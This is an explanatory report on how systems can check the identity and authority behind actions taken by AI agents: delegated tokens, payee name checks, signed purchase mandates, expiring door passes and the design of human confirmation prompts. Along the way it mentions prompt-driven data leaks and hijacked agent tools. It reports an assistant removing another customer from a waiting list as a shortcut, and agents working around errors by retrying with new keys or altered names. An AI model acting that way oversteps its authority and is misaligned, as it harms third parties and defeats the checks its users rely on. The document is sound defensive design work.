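The facilities agent can open every door in the Lisbon office because it works for many managers. Suppose a sales manager, who may admit visitors only to the main entrance, asks it to let someone into the server room. If the door system checks only whether the agent may call `grant_access`, the call succeeds even though the manager isn't allowed to grant that access.

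Security engineers call the agent in this case a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that acts for someone with fewer. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. In his example, as SC Media retells it, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) could write to the directory holding the billing files. A user directed the compiler's output to that directory, and the output overwrote the files. The compiler was working properly, but it used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

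This can happen without a language model. Hartman describes a fault in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which has access to all its customers' cloud accounts so that it can scan them for security problems. In February 2024, two security instructors reported that under certain conditions the service could disclose one customer's findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the fault critical.

Agents add a new way in, because anyone who can write to an agent can try to use its rights. In *Agentic AI*, by the security company Quarkslab, a medical assistant leaks other patients' records in response to prompts alone. Quarkslab traces the fault to tools that trust the model, so rewriting the assistant's instructions wouldn't fix it. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* treats the Instagram account resets as another case.

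The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a company that grants a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action comes from the agent's trusted account.

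### Checking the manager, the person and the door

The remedy is object-level authorisation, in which the receiving system checks whether the requester may act on a particular record. Suppose Ana Reis, an invented manager, made the request for Maria. The system should check whether Ana may admit P-1047 through the Lisbon main entrance tomorrow, not only whether the facilities agent may call `grant_access`.

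For that, the door system has to know that the request came from Ana. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, offers a way to pass this on:

1. Ana signs in to the company's identity service and allows the agent to act for her.
2. The service issues a token, a short piece of signed data that names both Ana and the agent and expires within minutes.
3. The program around the agent attaches the token to the `grant_access` call.
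4. The door system verifies the signature and reads Ana's name from the token.
5. It looks up whom Ana may admit, and through which doors. It grants access only if both she and the agent have the necessary right.

In simplified form, the token might look like this:

```json
{ "sub": "ana.reis",
  "act": { "sub": "facilities-agent" },
  "aud": "lisbon-doors",
  "exp": "2026-10-07T15:10",
  "authorization_details": [
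    { "type": "door_access", "actions": ["grant"], "site": "Lisbon" } ] }
```

The `sub` field at the top names the person the agent works for, `act` names the agent, and `aud` names the only system that should accept the token. The last field belongs to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much narrower permissions than older tokens do. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *M* the set open to the manager, the door system should allow only

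*A* ∩ *M*,

the actions that are in both sets. The server room is in *A* but not in the sales manager's *M*, so the system rejects that call.

The model shouldn't supply Ana's name. If `requested_by` were an ordinary argument, the agent could fill in the wrong manager, or an outsider could get it to name a more senior one. The token never needs to pass through the model, and the model can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

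A quicker solution is to give the agent Ana's password. This avoids the confused deputy, because the agent could do only what Ana can. But it would have all of her access in every system she uses, and nobody could tell from the logs which actions were hers and which were the agent's. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against permanent keys, because anyone who gets hold of one can use it.

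The door system has to repeat the check on every call. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that a system approved at start-up. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component can then reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

Booking systems need object-level checks too. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) comments on a news report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. The agency sees this as an agent taking a shortcut to its goal. A customer presumably has no right to change someone else's place on a waiting list, so an object-level check should have rejected that call, whatever the agent's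 goal.

### When the manager may admit both Marias

Suppose Ana is allowed to admit anyone with a record at the Lisbon office, and the agent submits P-1074. The token is genuine, the agent is allowed to call the tool, and Ana is allowed to admit the former contractor through that door at that time. Every check passes, so the system gives the wrong Maria access.

Verifying Ana's rights more carefully wouldn't help. The door system calculates

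may(*u*, *p*, *d*),

which is 1 if user *u* may admit person *p* through door *d*, and 0 otherwise. Here *p* is the ID in the call. The ID that Ana meant doesn't appear in the formula, so if the result is 1 for both Marias, the check can't tell them apart.

Permission checks do catch some wrong IDs by accident, and they catch more when people's rights are narrow. If a manager may admit *k* of a company's *N* people, and an error replaces the right person with a random other one, the chance that the call still passes is

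(*k* − 1) / (*N* − 1).

If an agent picked the wrong person at random in a company of 5,000, a permission check would accept that person about 1% of the time for a manager who may admit 50 people, and every time for a manager who may admit everybody. But agents don't confuse people at random. Two people whom an agent mixes up may well share a name, a team or a project, which makes it more likely that the same manager has rights over both.

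To catch the wrong Maria, the door system needs a second detail about the person Ana meant. A developer could make `grant_access` require one:

```json
{ "person_id": "P-1074",
  "expected": { "name": "Maria Silva", "status": "current employee" },
  "site": "Lisbon" }
```

The system finds that P-1074 is a former contractor and rejects the call. This is the same comparison as in a reverse lookup, but here the receiving system makes it, so a badly written agent program can't skip it. The expected details have to come from the request or from Ana, because if the agent copies them from the record for P-1074, they will always match.

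| Check by the door system | Kind of check | Result for P-1074 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may call `grant_access` | permission | passes |
| Ana may admit this person through this door | permission | passes if she may admit both Marias |
| The name fits the ID | identity | passes, because both have the same name |
| The name and status fit the ID | identity | fails |
| The name and work email address fit the ID | identity | fails |

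### Comparing the payee's name with the account

Bank transfers now have an identity check of this kind. In the past, banks generally delivered a transfer by account number and ignored the name, so a payment to "Tejo Lifts" would reach whoever held the account. The UK introduced a service called Confirmation of Payee in 2020 to compare the two. The EU's version is Verification of Payee, which payment providers in the euro area have had to offer since 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) and Kirchmann, in *Verification of Payee*, describe how it works:

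1. The payer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with that of the account holder.
4. It returns one of four answers: match, close match, no match or verification not possible. With a close match, the payer also sees the holder's name.

The check only warns the payer, who can still send the money if it doesn't return a match. A program around an agent can be stricter and hold every such payment.

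How much this helps depends on where the agent got the name. In the worked example below, the user wants to pay Tejo Lifts, and the company also has a supplier called Tejo Logistics.

| What went wrong | Name sent | Account holder | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used another supplier's account number | Tejo Lifts | another supplier | no match |
| A forged invoice contained the attacker's account number | Tejo Lifts | the attacker | no match |
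| The agent opened the wrong record and took the name and number from it | Tejo Logistics | Tejo Logistics | match |
| The agent opened the wrong record, but the program sent the name from the user's request | Tejo Lifts | Tejo Logistics | close match or no match |
| Two payees have the same name | Maria Silva | the other Maria Silva | match |

Checking that the payee's name matches the account number works well against forged invoices and mixed-up numbers, which an IBAN's check digits can't detect. It doesn't help when the name and number come from the same wrong record. The program should therefore send the name the user gave, even though a shortened or informal name will cause more false alarms. Outdated lists of saved payees also cause false alarms. ABBL's *Payments* (2025), from Luxembourg's banking association, recommends that customers update theirs.

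If the bank responds to a close match by naming the holder as "Tejo Logistics", an agent may treat the difference as a spelling error, enter that name, try again and get a match. Agents in the retry tests did something similar when they chose a new key to get around an error. It would be safer for the program to show the holder's name to the user but not to the agent.

The check also doesn't cover every payment, because corporate customers can opt out, according to Treasury Today. The EU rules allow this when a customer sends many payments as one package, as a company might do to pay its suppliers every month. A company that lets an agent prepare such packages has a good reason to keep the check.

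According to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026), 2,768 payment providers had joined the European scheme by April 2026, all but 25 of them in the euro area. The council, which runs the scheme, has consulted on extending it to countries, including the UK, that use the euro payment system but are outside the European Economic Area. Until the scheme is extended, the check on a euro transfer from Lisbon to a British account may well return "verification not possible". The next major version of the rules is due to take effect in November 2027.

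Checks before payment are becoming more important as transfers get faster. The European Payments Council counted 10.1 billion instant transfers in the euro area in 2025, 73% more than the year before. It has also consulted on a procedure for recovering part of a fraudulent transfer when the recipient's account no longer holds the full amount.

### Signed mandates for purchases

A name check establishes who will receive the money, but not whether the user wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses whether the user wanted it. Payment systems normally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, which isn't the case when an agent makes the purchase. *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three things the protocol is supposed to establish: whether the user allowed the purchase, whether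 the request reflects what the user intended, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

The protocol does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user wants and permits. A digital signature is a code calculated from the text with a secret key. If anyone changes the text afterwards, even by one character, the signature no longer fits. For a purchase without the user present, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes two kinds of mandate. Applied to Maria's hotel room, they would work roughly like this:

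1. The user signs an intent mandate with the rules for the purchase, such as one room in Lisbon for tomorrow night at no more than €150.
2. The agent looks for a room that fits.
3. The agent generates a cart mandate that contains the hotel, the room and the price.
4. Before accepting payment, the receiving systems can verify the signatures and compare the cart with the rules.

If the agent tries to spend €180, the cart breaks the rules, and the seller or payment provider can reject it. A user who is present can approve the cart itself, which ties the permission to one merchant and one exact amount.

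Card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number. The network can then recognise an agent's payment and apply limits to it.

These checks can't catch a problem that the rules don't cover. The intent mandate above doesn't mention cancellation terms or distance from the office, so a non-refundable room 30 kilometres away would satisfy it. A signature also can't show that the mandate was right. If the agent drafts a mandate to pay Tejo Logistics and the user signs it without noticing the mistake, the mandate, the cart and the payment will all match. The wrong payment then has a signed record behind it, which may make it harder for the user to dispute.

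The link between an agent and its user is another weak point. According to NIST, a business may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human, especially if the consumer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is developing credentials that tie an agent to a person, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases. Two industry coalitions want records that clearly separate what the human intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They expect trust in purchases by agents to erode without strong accountability, particularly for expensive purchases.

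The protocol also started with card payments. Its designers meant it to work with any payment method, but PYMNTS lists real-time bank transfers among the planned additions. Companies often pay suppliers' invoices by bank transfer, so the payee name check was the more relevant protection for Tejo Lifts when the protocol launched.

### Holding a room before booking it

A booking system can limit mistakes by splitting a booking into two calls, one that sets the room aside and one that buys it. Suppose an invented hotel service works like this:

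1. The search returns offer `OF-5521`. This ID stands for one type of room, the dates, the price and the cancellation terms, and it expires after 15 minutes.
2. The agent sends `OF-5521` with the guest's name. The service sets a room aside for 20 minutes and returns a hold ID and a summary.
3. The program compares the summary with the user's request.
4. The agent confirms the hold, and the service charges the card.
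5. If the agent doesn't confirm in time, the hold lapses and the room goes back on sale.

The service stores a room's price and dates together under one offer ID, so the agent can't combine the price of one room with the dates of another. If the agent comes back after half an hour, the service returns "offer expired" instead of charging a new price without warning.

If the agent holds a room in the wrong hotel, the program can still catch the mistake before anyone pays. An unclear error also does less harm at this stage. If the agent retries and holds two rooms, the extra hold expires by itself. The confirming call still needs an idempotency key, because that call charges the card.

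Every hold may lose the hotel another customer, so a service that receives many requests from agents will probably shorten its holds or limit how many one customer can have. Neither the offer ID nor the hold shows whether the agent chose the right offer. `OF-5512` may be as valid as `OF-5521` but stand for a room in Porto, so the comparison in step 3 is still needed.

Name matching can also catch bookings for the wrong traveller. An airline can compare the name on a new ticket with the name on the frequent-flyer account the agent entered. If the agent enters Mario Silva's account for Maria's ticket, the airline can reject the booking at once. But if an employee and a contractor are both called Maria Silva, the names match even when the agent enters the wrong account, and the confirmation may go to the contractor's email address. Unless the airline also compares dates of birth, the error may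 not be found until someone checks the ticket against the employee's passport at the airport.

### Door passes that expire

For doors, the system can limit what a mistaken grant is worth. Instead of adding a person to the list of people who may enter the building, it can issue a pass for certain doors, certain hours and a certain number of uses:

```json
{ "pass_id": "PA-0388", "person_id": "P-1074",
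  "doors": ["Lisbon main entrance"],
  "from": "2026-10-08T09:00", "to": "2026-10-08T17:00",
  "max_entries": 3 }
```

This pass still belongs to the wrong Maria, but it doesn't open the server room, and it stops working at 17:00 even if nobody notices the error. Limiting it to one entry would reduce the risk further, but it would also stop the right Maria from getting back in after lunch.

NIST similarly advises that an agent's own credentials be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one receiving system. A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it expires soon. Making the pass short-lived as well reduces the harm when an honest agent chooses the wrong person.

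How quickly the company can revoke a pass depends on how the door readers check it. If a reader contacts the central system every time someone presents a badge, a revocation works immediately. Some readers instead keep a local list and update it at intervals, so a revoked pass can keep working until the next update. Suppose the readers update once an hour, at a quarter past. If a colleague discovers the mistake at 8:40 and revokes the pass, the contractor can still walk in at 9:00, so someone would also have to call reception.

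A revocation can also remove the wrong permissions. An agent that calls `revoke_access` for a person may remove all of that person's permissions, or those of the other Maria. It is safer to revoke by the pass ID, `PA-0388`, which the door system returned when it granted access, because that removes only the mistaken pass.

### What public bodies advise

Official work on agents' identity and authorisation is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a project on the subject, mostly as questions. These include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

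NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announces a talk on 10 November 2026 about what NIST has learned from them. NCCoE's official project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, built on existing standards such as OAuth. The project may also cover ways to track where an agent's data came from.

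The first phase covers agents that companies run themselves, and Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That phase would therefore cover the facilities agent and its company's doors, but not a hotel that receives bookings from strangers' agents. Most of the questions are about permission: who the agent is, what it may do, and how to record what it did. The question closest to the problem of the two Marias is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, because a receiving system needs some statement of intent to compare the record with.

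The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance are more restrictive. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Following this advice literally would rule out most supplier payments and many door permissions. A one-day pass for the main entrance might still count as low risk, but permanent access to the server room would not.

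## When should a person confirm the action, and what should they be shown?

An agent should ask a person to confirm an action when the loss this is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of asking. This depends heavily on whether people read such questions carefully, and many don't. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands that appeared among routine approval requests. A hospital trial suggests that people make fewer mistakes when they must type details of the person they mean than when they only click to confirm.

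### When a question pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has the wrong record, *c* the share of such errors that the person would catch, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Rules of this kind predate today's agents. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Eric Horvitz, who used expected gains and losses to decide when software should offer a service.

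Here is the rule applied to three actions, with invented numbers. The agent has the wrong record in 2% of cases, and a manager who is asked to confirm catches 80% of these errors. Answering takes the manager 40 seconds, which costs €0.50 at €45 an hour.

| Action | Loss from an error | What a question saves on average | Ask? | Asking pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
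| Book a meeting room | €5 | €0.08 | no | 12.5% |
| Transfer €500 | €500 | €8.00 | yes | 0.13% |
| Grant a door permission | €1,000 | €16.00 | yes | 0.06% |

The loss for the door is an average, which assumes that the wrong person uses the pass to do harm in one case out of 20 and that the harm comes to €20,000. Nobody knows such figures precisely, but the decision often doesn't require precision. Here, asking the person to confirm is worthwhile unless the average loss from a wrong door permission is below about €31.

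The chance of an error also varies from request to request. If the company has two rooms with nearly the same name and the agent picks the wrong one 20% of the time, asking the person saves €0.80 on average, which makes it worthwhile even for a room. If a payee has a unique name and the chance of an error is only 0.1%, asking about the €500 transfer saves €0.40 on average and isn't quite worth it. The confidence gate's many deferrals and the extra questions under re-verification could therefore be worthwhile for payments but not for draft emails.

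### How much a second check adds

A program can use an automatic check to decide which requests the user should confirm. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 requests have the wrong record. A check that flags 80% of them finds 16 and misses 4. If it also flags 5% of the 980 correct requests, the user gets 65 questions, of which 49, or about three in four, are unnecessary.

With a second check, the number of errors left is

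*n* × *m*₁ × *m*₂,

where *n* is the number of wrong records, *m*₁ the share that the first check misses, and *m*₂ the share of those that the second check misses too. If the two checks are independent, *m*₂ is still 20%. If both rely on the same faulty directory, *m*₂ can be 100%.

| Checks | Errors left | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 49 |
| Two independent checks, and the program asks if either raises an alarm | 0.8 | about 96 |
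| Two checks that rely on the same faulty directory | 4 | at least 49 |
| Two independent checks, and the program asks only if both raise an alarm | 7.2 | about 2 |

Real checks will usually fall in between. If the directory caused two of the four errors that the first check missed, an otherwise independent second check leaves 2.4 errors.

Each further check also finds fewer errors per question. The first causes about three needless questions for every error it finds, and the second about 15. If each question costs €0.50, the first check is worthwhile when an error costs more than about €2, and the second when an error costs more than about €8. Both are clearly worthwhile for the transfer, but the second isn't worthwhile for the meeting room.

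All these figures assume the user answers every question correctly. If the user recognises only half of the 16 wrong records that the first check flags, 12 errors remain instead of 4.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked its user for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people's tendency to stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests, but that alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

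The company's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

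People may do better with their own files or money, since the testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. That reviewer mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It might well allow a one-day door pass for the wrong Maria, because that looks like a routine request.

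Still, a catch rate of 5% would change the answers in the first table. Asking about the €500 transfer would save €0.50, exactly what the question costs. Asking about the door would save €1, which is more than it costs, but 19 out of 20 wrong passes would get through.

Needless questions can also make useful ones less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a program that asks a reviewer about 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. In the previous example, if the program asks about all 1,000 requests and the user catches 5% of the errors, the questions prevent one error. If it asks only about the 65 flagged requests and the user catches half of the errors among them, the questions prevent eight.

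People who get too many requests may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files.

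In preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users' oversight often lapsed without them realising it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Users' confidence is therefore a poor test of a confirmation screen. A better test would be to plant a few harmless wrong records and count how many of them users catch.

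Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Perhaps they read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and easier to understand, though they may also disagree with plans more often. Approving a plan wouldn't protect Maria, because the agent writes it before the directory returns P-1047 and P-1074.

### Where in the task to ask

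It is usually best for the agent to ask for confirmation after it has chosen a record and before it does anything hard to undo. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person for review. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who may change the call's arguments. This would help in the case of the two Marias, because the user could replace P-1074 with P-1047 instead of only rejecting the call.

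On long tasks, an agent may need to ask the user a question earlier than the final action, because errors add up over many steps even when the error rate is low. Zhou and colleagues built a model that times these questions to minimise the user's total time, including time spent finding an error and redoing the work after it. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's questions reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

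This model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. The agent may be able to correct a shopping cart, but it can't take back a transfer to a stranger. Developers should therefore make the agent ask the user to confirm a payment before sending it, even if the time-saving schedule doesn't include a question at that point. If the program locks the ID that the user confirmed, one confirmation can cover a door pass, a desk booking and a welcome email for the same person.

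### What the question should show

"Grant access to P-1074?" gives the user no way to notice a mistake. "Grant access to Maria Silva?" is hardly better, because both people have that name. The question should include the person's name, role and employer, as well as the door and the hours.

These details have to come from the record the call will affect. If the agent writes the question itself, it may describe the accountant while its call contains the contractor's ID. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when eight people tried existing agents. The most common error was that the agent's description differed from what it had done. In one travel task, the list of actions included a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

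A safer confirmation for the door pass would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a `grant_access` call, and the program holds it.
2. The program takes P-1074 from the held call and fetches that person's record.
3. Ordinary code puts the details from the record into a fixed form, together with the door and hours from the call.
4. The program adds the user's original request, word for word, and any other records that matched it.
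5. If the user approves, the program sends exactly the call it held. If any argument has changed, it asks again.

The user might then see this (the details are invented):

```
Request:      Give Maria Silva access to the Lisbon office
              tomorrow from 9:00 to 17:00
Person:       Maria Silva, lift technician (P-1074)
Employer:     Tejo Lifts, contract ended 30 June 2026
Door:         Lisbon main entrance
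Hours:        8 October 2026, 9:00 to 17:00
Other match:  Maria Silva, accountant, current employee
```

The last line matters because a user who sees only one option may accept it without knowing there was another, as the customer buying blue earbuds did. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes US guidance on hospital records that similarly recommends a warning when a search returns several patients with the same or similar names.

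The form is only as accurate as the directory. If the directory has the two statuses swapped, the person confirming might be able to spot the mistake only from the role or employer.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of a confirmation request affects people's decisions. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file with the full invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

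| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rules and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

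Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each kind of request. People approved 7 of 40 violations that were visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, with the best request and 10 of 40 with the log. These violations are the closest to paying the wrong payee, although the test didn't include any mix-ups between similar records.

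People probably also paid more attention than they would at work, because they had only 12 actions to review and half were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The volunteers also rejected 14% of legitimate actions when they saw the most detailed request. Needless refusals add to the cost of asking. If *r* is the chance that a person refuses a correct action and *D* the cost of that refusal, the full rule is

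*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *D*.

If people refuse 14% of correct actions and each of these refusals costs €2 in delay, this adds about €0.27 to the €0.50 cost of each question. Asking is still clearly worthwhile for the transfer and the door.

### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for years. A doctor opens the wrong patient's electronic record and orders a drug or a test. As with the two Marias, the order is valid and the doctor has permission to place it.

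To count orders placed for the wrong patient, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that a clinician cancelled and then placed again for a different patient. The clinician had to cancel the first order within ten minutes and place the new one within the next ten, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. When the researchers followed up 223 such cases, 170 were real mix-ups. By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000.

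The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions:

- **Control:** the clinician placed orders as usual.
- **Verification alert:** the screen displayed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicked once to confirm.
- **Re-entry:** the clinician had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened.

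The alert reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Typing the details worked considerably better than clicking, but more than half of the errors remained. The trial measured only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes, so it provides little evidence about errors that nobody noticed.

Some extra restrictions and alerts don't help. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) compared limits of one and four open records in a trial with 3,356 clinicians. The error rates were about the same, with 90.7 errors per 100,000 ordering sessions under the one-record limit and 88.0 under the four-record limit. Weatherford and colleagues found that some clinicians under such limits reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's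 login. Lambert (2022) studied alerts that asked for a missing diagnosis and found no significant change in wrong-patient orders, so making people think about the diagnosis doesn't necessarily make them check whose record is open.

### What carries over to agents

The percentages probably don't carry over to agents, because agents and clinicians make different mistakes. Weatherford and colleagues cite a 2013 study that traced most wrong-patient orders to interruptions, after which clinicians sometimes stayed in the wrong record. *Risk factors for wrong-patient medication orders in the emergency department* (Krummrey, Sauter and Hautz, 2024) found more mix-ups between patients of the same sex in nearby rooms, but no significant link with similar names. Room location doesn't matter to an agent, but shared names did cause errors in the tests by Suresh Babu and Indukuri.

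Re-entry seems to work because the clinician has to recall who the patient is. An agent that had to type the initials would copy them from the record it had already chosen. So the user would have to supply the detail, and the program would have to ask for it before showing the record. For example, it could ask which department Maria works in. If the user types "accounting" and P-1074 belongs to a lift technician, the program holds the call, even if the user would have clicked "approve" without reading.

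The detail also has to differ between the possible matches, so initials would be useless for the two Marias. A user who doesn't know Maria's department would need a different question. Typing an answer for every booking would soon become tiresome, so this check makes most sense for actions like a payment to a new account or permanent access to a server room.

Some of the hospital measures work without requiring staff to confirm anything. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of these errors in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included the patient's photo. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the gap. A later study led by Adelman compared ways of displaying photos. According to AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records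 Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a photo at the top of the screen worked about as well as one in a pop-up that required a click. Adelman thought the pop-up's small extra benefit was probably not worth the alert fatigue.

Clearer names can help too. A 50-bed unit for newborns replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that include the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The change reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 36%, according to Columbia University. Descriptive handles such as `maria-employee` might similarly help a person reading an agent's activity.

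For low-stakes, reversible actions, an agent could include such details in its closing message. If it wrote "Maria Silva, lift technician at Tejo Lifts, has access to the Lisbon office tomorrow", the manager could notice the mistake and withdraw the pass before 9:00, without having to confirm the action first.
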